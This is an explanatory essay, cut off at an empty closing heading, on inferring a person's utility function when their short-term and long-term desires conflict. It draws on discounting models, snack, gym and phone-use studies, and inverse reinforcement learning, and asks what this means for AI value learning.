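# Inferring a person's utility function from short-term and long-term desires, and how an AI maximising it could depart from human behaviour

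## What it means to give a person a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to model choice, and philosophers use them to work out what consistent preferences would look like. Some AI researchers want to infer one from a person's behaviour so that a machine can pursue what the person wants. This is hard because people want things now that they do not want for their future.

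A short-term desire is a want for something at or near the moment of choice, while a long-term desire is a want about how one's life or the world goes over months, years or longer. Someone who chooses each evening between play and work might have a short-term desire for a few hours of games and a long-term desire to be someone who works. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses this choice to model procrastination. The pleasure of play comes mostly on the evening itself, while the benefits of work arrive so late that working tomorrow seems about as good as working today. The person therefore prefers to play tonight and work from tomorrow onward. The same reasoning leads to the same plan the next day, so they end up playing every evening, which is the option they liked least of those the paper compares.

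If we infer this person's utility function from how they spend their evenings, it will rank play above work, but if we ask them what they want to do next month, they will rank work above play.

### Which preferences fit a utility function

The simplest utility functions only rank options. If a person would rather work than play and rather play than clean the oven, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences as well as 900, 2 and 1 do. For choices that involve risk, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to measure the gaps with three holidays: Amsterdam (worst), Bangkok and Cardiff (best). The method assigns 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then looks for a lottery between those two that the traveller finds exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that lottery has a three-quarters chance of Cardiff,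 Bangkok gets 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would represent the same preferences.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit a function of this kind if and only if they meet four conditions. Completeness means that the person can rank any two options, such as an evening of play and an evening of work, with ties allowed. Transitivity means that someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. Independence means that adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both options doesn't change the preference, so someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing. Continuity means that a modest gain can be worth risking any outcome, however bad, if the chance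 of that outcome is small enough. People take such a risk when they cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they dropped, though many of them would say that ten dollars isn't worth any chance of death.

Real preferences break these conditions. Some people probably can't compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers think rationality doesn't require them to. Philosophers call someone whose preferences run in a circle a money pump, because that person will trade A for B and B for C, then pay to trade C for A, ending up with what they started with and less money.

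The best-known violation concerns independence and goes back to the French economist Maurice Allais. Put a hundred tickets in a hat. In the first choice, one option pays 2,400 dollars whatever the ticket; the other pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain 2,400. In the second choice, one option pays 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets, the other pays 2,500 on 33, and all the remaining tickets pay nothing. Many of the same people now go for the 2,500. Write u for utility and set u(nothing) to 0. After cancelling the 66 tickets on which both options pay 2,400, the first choice requires

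0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500),

and the second requires exactly the reverse. No assignment of numbers satisfies both.

One reply is to describe the outcomes more finely. Someone who wins nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars feels regret, and if "nothing with regret" counts as a separate outcome, the contradiction disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a determined defender could excuse any violation this way. The same problem arises for the person with the games. If "play tonight" and "play on an evening next month" count as different goods, that person's preferences look orderly again, but only because nobody is comparing the two.

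### Rewards, ends and means

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, breaks utility into smaller pieces. A reward function scores each state or action as it occurs, and these scores combine into the agent's total. The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from that state onward. For the person in the example, the first hour at the desk has a low, perhaps negative, reward but a high value if it leads to a degree. The fourth hour of a game may well have a high reward and a low value.

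People's goals can be divided similarly. A terminal goal is wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is wanted because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant watches her choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she liked vegetables more or disliked the taste of all of them and ate them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

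Wanting to work is just as ambiguous. The person may want the salary, in which case they would happily take it without working. Or they may want to be someone who works, in which case an assistant that did the work for them would take away what they wanted.

### A preference that reverses

To compare tonight with next year, a model of choice needs a rule for delay. The usual rule is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a good loses weight for each step of delay. With a factor γ, the total score of a series of rewards is

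r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Barto writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and that the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. In exponential discounting, the factor is the same at every step, so a good d days away has a weight of γ to the power d. Hyperbolic discounting is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. The economist Richard Thaler found this kind of pattern when he asked people what later sum they would value as much as 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20 dollars for a wait of one month, 50 for a year and 100 for ten years, so the discount per day was far steeper over the first month than over the later years.

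*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the effect of the hyperbolic rule using two sums of money and the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay in days.

| When the person is choosing | 100 dollars, the earlier sum | 110 dollars, one day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today, between now and tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
| Today, between day 30 and day 31 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |
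| On day 30, between now and tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |

Today the person would much rather take 100 dollars now than 110 tomorrow. Asked to choose between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 in 31, they would rather wait the extra day for the 110. But on day 30 the choice is again between 100 now and 110 tomorrow, and they take the 100. Their preference switches nine days before the earlier payment, when the two sums have equal value (dividing each by one plus its delay in days gives 100/10 and 110/11, both 10). After that, they prefer the smaller sum.

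An exponential discounter never reverses their preference as the two sums get closer. The later sum is always worth 1.1 × γ times as much as the earlier one, where γ is the daily discount factor. Someone with a factor of 0.95 waits for the 110 whether the 100 is available today or on day 30. Someone with a factor of 0.85 is less patient and takes the 100 in both cases.

The weight 1/(1 + d) is far too steep to describe anyone's finances, since it makes 100 dollars in a month worth about three dollars today. But the reversal also occurs with less steep weights. Evans and colleagues use the more general weight 1/(1 + kd) in their models, where k sets the steepness, and any k above 0.1 produces the reversal for these two sums.

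An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan and later prefers to abandon it despite having learned nothing new. Someone who cancels a picnic because of a new forecast is not time-inconsistent, because they have learned something. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they usually mean this sort of apparent change of mind, and gives procrastination as an example. Richards (2012) calls preferences time-consistent when a person choosing between two future dates would make the same choice once the earlier date arrives.

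Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions don't rule out the reversal. On any single day, the person choosing between the two sums can rank every option without contradicting themselves, and so has a utility function, but the function is different on day 30. Pitis therefore adds a separate condition, dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's preferences. People who don't meet this condition can still protect a plan. Ulysses wanted to hear the sirens and still get home, so he had himself tied to the mast because he expected his preferences to change at their island.

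It is less clear how much of ordinary impatience works this way. If people discounted hyperbolically, they should shift towards the smaller, sooner sum more often than away from it as it comes closer. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012) reports studies that put the question to the same people at different times and found shifts towards patience as often as shifts towards impatience. It suggests that other psychological mechanisms are behind some of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting.

 

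The economist Enke offers errors of calculation as another explanation. The same anomalies appear when people have to apply a discount several times to money they will receive immediately. People who make these errors also tend to show the anomalies in choices about time, and estimates that ignore the errors greatly overstate impatience. Someone inferring a utility function would therefore want to correct a reversal that comes from a slip in arithmetic, but a reversal that comes from a real pull towards the present may reflect something the person wants.

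### Why anyone would want one for an AI

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah sets out the case for inferring a utility function instead of writing the AI's goal by hand or training the AI to imitate people. Small errors in a handwritten goal can lead to bad results, and nobody seems likely to get the goal right by thinking hard. An AI trained to imitate people would at best be as good as a person. An AI that had learned what people care about, and was better than they are at achieving it, could do more for them than they could do for themselves.

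The target would be an idealised utility function, the one that remains after removing a person's mistakes, ignorance and lapses. People dispute whether such a function exists. Shah argues that one could in principle rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. A commenter objected that this argument depends entirely on what "best" means, and that nobody has a standard for checking the ranking. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because the construction shows that a function exists only if we already have the ranking, which is the hard part to produce.

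Another online essay, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, separates two claims. The first is that a utility function is a useful model of people's current preferences. The second is that a person with enough time and resources to reflect would arrive at values that fit a utility function. The play-and-work example is evidence against the first claim but does not settle the second.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter argued that a consistent approximation of inconsistent preferences loses little, because no system can fully satisfy them anyway. Another gave an example of what might be lost: they love their children and like chocolate, but at any given moment they are much more likely to want a break from the children than from the chocolate. They would want an AI to put their stronger preference, for their children, above their steadier one, for chocolate, but did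 not know how to state that as a general rule.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much of this an AI needs to settle depends on what its builders want it to do. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ends of a range. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing the person's goals after their death, and from month to month it might do things they would never have thought of, if those served what they really want. In narrow value learning, the AI learns the person's current subgoals, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it does not pursue wildly different short-term goals for the sake of their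 long-term values.

Christiano thinks the ambitious version is hard partly because people give inconsistent answers to simple questions. One of his examples is how to weigh the activities we really want to pursue against those we enjoy in the moment. He thinks that in many such cases there is unlikely to be "a unified notion of 'what I want'". If he is right, the person with the games has no hidden ranking of play and work for a better method to uncover, and whoever builds the function will have to invent part of it.

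Narrow value learning avoids much of this. Christiano defends it at some length, though he grants that it may not be enough once machines can make much better long-term plans than people can. It does not, however, resolve the conflict between what the person wants in the evening and what they want the next morning. At eight o'clock the person's subgoal is to finish a level of the game. An assistant that helps with that is doing narrow value learning correctly, but the person may wish the next morning that it had not helped.

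Getting from such a person to one idealised utility function takes six steps:

1. Choose the evidence, since choices, stated wishes and later regrets record different mixtures of short-term and long-term desire.
2. Model the person's mistakes, so that giving in to temptation does not automatically count as a preference.
3. Separate what they want for itself from what they want as a means.
4. Decide which desires count when they conflict.
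5. Combine the desires that count into one objective.
6. Extend that objective to situations the person has never faced.

An error at any step ends up in the function the AI maximises and may lead it to act in ways the person never would. The builders' seventh job is therefore to test the function before the AI acts on it.

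## Choosing the evidence: what choices, stated wishes and later judgements record

The evening choices of the person with the games point to one utility function, and their plans for next month point to the opposite one. An AI's designers could also collect ratings, brain scans or a diary entry from the morning after, which would probably contain some regret.

### Snacks for next week and snacks for now

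On-the-spot choices are the easiest evidence to collect, because phones, tills and websites already record them. People also face the consequences of their choices, so choices are harder to fake than statements. Their weakness is that they show short-term desires at full strength.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, measured how much difference this makes. They visited 200 employees at firms in Amsterdam and offered each a free snack, to be chosen then and delivered in a week. The choice was between fruit (an apple or a banana) and crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar. A week later they returned and, without mentioning the first choice, asked each person which snack they wanted right away. They made each visit either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry, giving four groups of 50.

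| When choosing a week ahead | When eating the snack | Chose fruit a week ahead | Chose fruit on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 11 | 4 |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 23 | 6 |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 28 | about 9 |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 37 | 15 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages who changed their minds. About half the employees chose fruit for next week, and about one in six chose it on the day. Roughly 70 of the 99 who had picked fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had only been unsure what they wanted, similar numbers should have switched each way.

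Read and van Leeuwen explain the reversal with a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting, in which everything after the present loses the same extra fraction of its weight. Suppose an apple is worth 25 while you eat it and 200 later, a chocolate bar is worth 100 at both times, and anything in the future counts for half. If you choose on the spot, the apple scores 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150. If you choose a week ahead, everything is in the future, so the apple scores half of 225, or 112.5, and the chocolate half of 200, or 100.

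Advance choices remove this extra weight on the present, which makes them better evidence of long-term desires, but passing states still affect them. When people chose a snack to eat after lunch the following week, 22 of the 50 who were hungry at the time picked something unhealthy, compared with 13 of the 50 who had just eaten. The first group's hunger would have passed long before the snack arrived, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a long-term desire.

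Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a larger test with 389 grocery shoppers in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The shoppers filled a free basket a week ahead, and on delivery day the driver surprised them with an offer to exchange up to four items. In the first week 46% swapped something, and the swaps left the baskets with less fruit and vegetables and more calories. For the shoppers who swapped nothing, it would hardly matter whether an AI learned from their advance choices or their choices at the door, but for the others it would matter a lot. Sadoff and colleagues estimated a utility function from each set of choices. According to the one based on advance choices, swapping lowered the median swapper's utility by around 5%, while the one based on choices at the door showed a gain of about as much.

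### Contracts that rest on a forecast

Advance choices take longer to collect than on-the-spot ones, and many depend on a prediction about oneself that may be wrong, as with gym contracts. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied health clubs, two of which sold a ten-visit pass for 100 dollars. At that price, a flat fee of 80 dollars a month saved money only for someone who went more than eight times a month, so anyone who chose the flat fee would seem to want a lot of exercise.

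DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England clubs over three years. Members who paid the full monthly fee went an average of 4.3 times a month, at more than 17 dollars a visit. Of these members, 80% would have saved money with passes. Over a whole membership, they overpaid by about 600 of the 1,400 dollars they spent. Gym-goers in a small survey at a shopping mall expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, while the clubs' members went 4.17 times. The comparison is rough because these were different people, but like the contract choices, it suggests that people overestimate how often they will go.

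An AI would conclude from the contracts alone that these members exercise at least twice a week, but it might conclude from the attendance records alone that they barely care about exercise. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that people overestimate their future self-control, or how efficiently they will get things done. Some members may also have wanted a flat fee because free extra visits would help them stick to a plan. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings too, in which case the contract is weak evidence of the members' desires.

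### How much phone use people would give up in advance

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure in minutes the gap between advance and on-the-spot choices. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly selected group could set a daily limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so participants were choosing in advance. The limits were optional, but the group's screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

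In a separate random draw, some participants were offered 2.50 dollars for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the next three weeks. Using the apps now therefore makes people want them more later. Allcott and colleagues' final estimate is larger than the effect of the limits because their model includes this habit, so each lapse also increases later use. In the model, people without any lapses would spend 48 minutes a day less on the apps, or 31%.

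Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more than you would have chosen in advance, so the 31% measures the gap between what people choose in the moment and what they would have chosen beforehand. It doesn't establish that people don't really want that share of their screen time, because the extra use counts as a mistake only if the advance choice is the one to trust. The figure also depends on modelling assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, and on volunteers who joined early in the pandemic, before short videos took over many of these apps.

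Individuals also vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, attributes less than 10 minutes of use a day to self-control problems for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants expressed no wish to change their phone use. An AI that cut everyone's scrolling by 31% would interfere needlessly with some people and do too little for others.

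### What people can put into words

Asking people what they want is quick, and they can say how they want to live in ten years, which no record of past choices covers. But they find it hard to describe even fairly simple preferences.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Afterwards the participants made 13 new choices themselves. One AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was given a participant's first 13 choices and predicted 74% of the new ones correctly. Another was given only the written instructions and predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the participant predicted 65%, so neither source added very much. Two past choices were enough to predict as accurately as the instructions did, as long as they came from the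 harder questions.

The problem seems to have been how participants wrote their instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions instead, based on a participant's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. Written instructions worked worst for people who often broke the independence condition, as people do in Allais's example with the tickets. Someone with unusual attitudes to risk has more to explain and may not realise it. Each additional violation went with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent given the instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given the choices.

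However, for 28% of participants, instructions gave more accurate predictions than choices did. When participants were asked which agent should act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

All of this took about 27 minutes and 12 dollars per participant, which makes past choices seem like inexpensive evidence. But Ellis and Huang scored the agents by whether they predicted what people chose later in the same session. By that standard, an agent that had watched the person with the games would score far better than one that had read "I want to be someone who works", because it would predict play every evening, even though the second agent might understand the person better. Ellis and Huang leave such cases, where temptation makes people choose differently from what they say they want, to future research.

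An AI can have both kinds of evidence, and which one it follows depends partly on the model. When the two sources pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Someone building an assistant could therefore favour one source without meaning to, through their choice of model.

The reasons people give for their choices deserve even less trust. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Very few noticed the swap. The rest happily explained, and some praised the woman's smile when the woman they had picked looked solemn.

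### Ratings at the time and judgements afterwards

An immediate rating takes a second to collect, but it mostly reflects how something felt and comes before most of the consequences. Asked for honest ratings, the person with the games would probably give the fourth hour of play five stars and the first hour at the desk two.

Judgements made afterwards can take the consequences into account, so some researchers want people to rate chatbots in hindsight. This means waiting, possibly for years, and relying on memory. Read and van Leeuwen point to evidence that people partly reconstruct their past desires from their present ones. When people recall their old social attitudes, their answers depend more on their current beliefs than on their earlier ones. Someone who feels guilty on a Sunday morning may therefore underrate how much they enjoyed Saturday night. Later judgements also reflect luck.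 A student who studies all evening and still fails the exam may regret the evening, even though studying was sensible.

Later judgements can also change surprisingly little. In the phone experiment, the participants whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut down scored slightly higher on an index of well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of that came from better concentration and less distraction. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change detectably. The cuts lasted six weeks at most, so bigger effects could have come later. But an AI that relied on reported happiness would have had little reason to reduce anyone's phone use, even though the limits people set for themselves were a clear reason to do so.

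### Wanting and liking in the brain

Brain measurements might avoid these problems. Muehlhauser and Helm report that neuroscientists have found neurons in primates whose firing rates track the expected value of each available option. If the brain computes something like utility, perhaps researchers could measure it directly.

One problem is that wanting something and liking it are separate processes. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that drive reward-seeking. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when sugar touched their tongues, they licked their lips just as healthy rats do, so they still liked food they no longer wanted. Craving can also grow while pleasure stays the same or fades, which Berridge thinks explains much of addiction. According to Muehlhauser and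 Helm's summary of the anatomy, small "hedonic hotspots" add pleasure to a sensation, while desire depends on the dopamine system.

On-the-spot choices mostly follow wanting, and immediate ratings come closer to liking. In people too, hunger seems to increase the desire for food but have little effect on how much they like the taste. The person with the games might feel more drawn to the console every month and enjoy it less. A log of their evenings would then show a strong preference for something that gives them little pleasure.

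Muehlhauser and Helm also describe two systems that put a value on actions. The model-free system repeats actions that were rewarded before, even if the situation has changed. The model-based system works out where an action would lead and whether that is desirable. Both influence the same choice, so a person can look inconsistent when the two valuations conflict. They suggest that the model-based system may contain "something like a 'hidden' utility function", which researchers could try to extract directly. Researchers would then treat a lapse as interference from a cruder system, instead of treating it as random error, as is usual.

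They offer this appealing idea only as a possibility, and the two systems don't match short-term and long-term desires. Someone can plan a weekend of gaming weeks ahead, which is model-based, and someone else can earn a degree by studying every evening out of habit. The method would also be hard to use in practice, because much of this research relies on brain scanners or electrodes that record single neurons, and few people would accept either for the sake of a better assistant.

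### Weak will or insincere words

The gap between what people say and what they do also has a less charitable explanation. Perhaps the person with the games just prefers games, and says they want to work because their parents and friends approve of it and saying so takes no effort. If that's right, the log of their evenings recorded their preference accurately, and an AI that steered them towards the desk would be acting on a wish they never had.

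This explains answers to surveys better than it explains the snacks. The employees in Amsterdam thought they would get whatever they picked, so choosing an apple meant giving up chocolate. Someone handed out free food at work on both days, so anyone who picked an apple to look healthy had the same motive a week later. Even if looking healthy seems like less of a sacrifice when the apple is a week away, a person who prefers looking healthy to chocolate in advance, and chocolate to looking healthy on the day, has still reversed their preference.

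A stricter test is whether people will pay for a commitment device, which restricts or penalises their own later choices. Someone who only pretends to want less screen time has no reason to pay for a lock on their phone. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, and 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them to the end. The surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their stated ideal, so some may have felt pressured, but a pretence would have been hard to keep up on their own phones for twelve weeks.

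People also accept commitments for bad reasons. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between 80 dollars with no conditions and 80 dollars only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second offer can't pay more than the first, yet 49% took it, apparently to make themselves go. With a threshold of 8 visits 64% took it, and with 16 visits 32%. But when the condition was going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, between 27% and 34% still took the conditional offer. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less, so they can't all have been fighting temptation. Some probably misjudged what the offers were worth, and some may have felt they ought to say yes.

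Carrera and colleagues therefore prefer a different measure. Suppose a member expects to go to the gym 8 times in the next four weeks. Raising their reward by a dollar per visit is then worth about 8 dollars to them as money. If they would pay 10 dollars for the increase, their willingness to pay the extra 2 dollars suggests that they want the added incentive to go. Individual answers are noisy, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, whereas errors in responses to a yes-or-no offer don't. On average, members valued getting their future selves to the gym at between 1.78 and 3 dollars per extra visit. These amounts are modest, but they would be hard to explain if nobody really wanted to exercise more.

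Someone can refuse to commit to a plan and still sincerely want to follow it. In the grocery study, Sadoff and colleagues later let shoppers lock in their baskets, and 53% did. The rate was 44% among those who had swapped items before and 60% among those who hadn't. The swappers may have liked swapping, but they may also have failed to foresee that they would do it again. The gym experiment gives some support to the second explanation. When Carrera and colleagues told members how often they had been going, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits, the members valued an incentive to attend more highly, though fewer of them took the all-or-nothing contracts.

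A broken commitment also doesn't show that the wish was fake. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment with savings accounts in which low-income customers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for missing it. Of these customers, 55% defaulted and lost money. They presumably wanted to save when they signed up, and either misjudged themselves or set the penalty too low.

For the person with the games, a reasonable test would be to offer to lock their console tomorrow evening and see what they would pay. The test should also include an offer to lock away their textbooks, because someone who would pay for both is probably just agreeable. If they would pay only for the console lock, they mean what they say about wanting to work, even if they spend tonight playing.

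## Inferring preferences from someone who gives in to temptation

An AI that has only a log of evenings spent playing can still infer that the person wants to work, if it has a model of how people give in to temptation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour by assuming a model of how the person chooses and looking for rewards that would lead someone who chooses that way to behave as the person did. The same log can therefore yield different desires under different models of choice.

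### Slips at random

In the simplest model, people always take the option they value most. A single evening at the desk would then be impossible for someone who values play more. Researchers therefore often use the softmax rule, which makes better options more likely but not certain:

probability of choosing a ∝ exp(α × value of a)

The number α sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. If one of two options is worth 2 points more than the other, someone with α = 1 takes the better one 88% of the time, and someone with α = 3 takes it 99.8% of the time.

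We can use the rule in reverse to infer how much more a person values one option than another from how often they choose each. If α is 1 and the person plays on nine evenings out of ten, play must be worth about 2.2 points more to them than work, because the odds of playing are 9 to 1 and exp(2.2) is about 9.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists use the same formula, which they call multinomial logit, but derive it differently. Their agent always takes the best option, and its choices look random only because an observer can't see everything that makes an option good. On this reading, the one evening of work was the right choice for reasons missing from the log. AI researchers more often treat it as an error. Both readings give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the log which is correct, but an assistant ought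 to respect the choice if there was a hidden reason for it and correct it if it was an error.

Inverse reinforcement learning can work well in narrow tasks. According to Rawat and Rust, its largest published application used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Random wrong turns presumably cancel out over that many trips, but giving in to temptation doesn't, because it always biases choices in the same direction. As long as α is above zero, the softmax rule gives the higher value to whichever of two options the person picks more often. It will therefore rank play above work for the person with the games, even if α is set low to reflect how unreliable their choices are.

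### Slips in one direction

Evans and colleagues model temptation as part of how the agent plans. Their agent walks through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another, which can be negative, one step later, so a meal can be enjoyable at first and regrettable afterwards. Utility that is d steps away gets the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kd).

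Suppose k is 1. A donut gives 10 points on arrival and takes away 8 one step later, for a total of 2. A vegetarian café gives 4 points on arrival and 4 more one step later, for a total of 8. The shortest way to the café passes the donut shop.

| Where the agent is | Donut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: donut 3 steps away, café 5 | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 | 4/6 + 4/7 = 1.24 |
| One step before the donut shop | 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33 | 4/4 + 4/5 = 1.80 |
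| At the donut shop's door, café 2 steps away | 10/1 − 8/2 = 6.00 | 4/3 + 4/4 = 2.33 |

At the start, the agent prefers the café. One step before the donut shop, it prefers the donut, and at the door it prefers the donut by a wide margin.

The agent's behaviour depends on whether it foresees this. A naive planner assumes that its later self will weigh the options as it does now, so it sets off for the café by the shortest route and ends up eating a donut. A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices correctly. If a route that avoids the donut shop takes 7 steps, the café is worth 4/8 + 4/9 = 0.94 by that route, slightly more than the 0.90 for the donut, so the sophisticated planner takes the detour. If the detour takes 8 steps, the café is worth only 0.84, and the planner heads straight for the donut even though it knows about its weakness in advance.

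In the model, the two planners differ in one detail. Each works out the value of an action by simulating what it will do next:

value of an action at delay d = utility now/(1 + kd) + expected value of what follows, at delay d + 1

When the naive planner simulates its choice three steps ahead, it measures delay from today, so it uses the weights for d = 3. The sophisticated planner resets d to 0 for that choice, because the delay will be zero when it makes the choice.

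### Working backwards from the route

Evans and colleagues describe each possible agent by its utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), its discount rate k and its reliability α. They start with a uniform prior over a bounded range for each of these. For every combination, a program calculates how likely that agent would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to update the combination's probability. Having a probability for each combination matters because one route usually has several explanations.

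In the donut example with α = 1, a naive agent sets off for the café 58% of the time and, once at the door, goes in for a donut 97.5% of the time, so it does both with probability 57%. An agent without discounting compares the same totals at both points. The more it favours donuts at the door, the less likely it was to set off for the café, so its probability of doing both is at most 25%. After five walks in which the agent does both, the naive explanation makes the evidence about 60 times more likely than any explanation without discounting does.

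An AI that doesn't consider that the agent might be time-inconsistent will get the ranking wrong. If it watches the agent at the door many times, it will see the agent choose the donut 97.5% of the time. Using the softmax rule without discounting, it will infer that the donut is worth 3.67 points more than the café, when the donut's total is actually 6 points lower. Watching more choices at the door will make the AI more confident in the wrong answer.

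Evans and colleagues ran their program on three walks by one agent, which ate donuts twice and once took the long way round to the café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. This probability rose when they gave very noisy agents a lower prior probability. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the trip to the café only as noise.

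A probability of 0.59 indicates only modest confidence, and some of the doubt is justified. An agent that takes the long way round may be avoiding temptation, or it may be heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing that the shop is closed. Without information about the agent's beliefs, the program has to allow for both explanations.

Evans and colleagues tested whether these inferences were sensible by asking people to make them too. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the walk that ended at the donut shop or the detour to the café, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the walk to the donut shop and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without the earlier ones and explained it in their own words.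 They gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences as explanations more often than temptation, and the program's top three explanations for each walk matched theirs.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same three walks as the program, and 27 of them (54%) thought the agent preferred the café, about what random guessing would produce. The result still suggests that people don't just count visits, since counting would have favoured the donut shop.

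These experiments test whether the program guesses as people do about a figure on a grid, so they can't show whether it would guess correctly about a real person. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard than human guesses as a priority for later work.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Better data and faster computers would solve many of the practical problems. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The AI must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano thinks researchers have made very little progress on this problem, even under these assumptions.

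Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model would only repeat the person's lapses. To do better than the person, the AI needs a model of their mistakes to identify which behaviour to discard. Researchers can't use accuracy to check whether that model is right, because a model that treats the lapses as mistakes can make the same predictions as one that treats them as preferences.

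Christiano also doubts that the brain contains a principled answer. If scientists found that the human brain optimises something, he thinks it would most likely be reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's values. He accepts that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doesn't expect them to be enough for designing a city or running a company.

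The donut example depends on a decision to count every moment equally. Counted that way, the café is the better choice, because its utilities add up to 8 and the donut's to 2. Evans and colleagues treat the extra weight on the present as part of how the agent plans, not part of what it wants. This seems reasonable for donuts, but less obviously so for someone who gives up every holiday to save for a retirement they may not live to see.

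A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that when a preference is undefined or very uncertain, the AI could try to maximise the person's agency, even if this predictably satisfies fewer of their preferences. This fallback would help only if the AI recognised its uncertainty, and an AI with no concept of temptation would be quite confident that the person wanted the donuts.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

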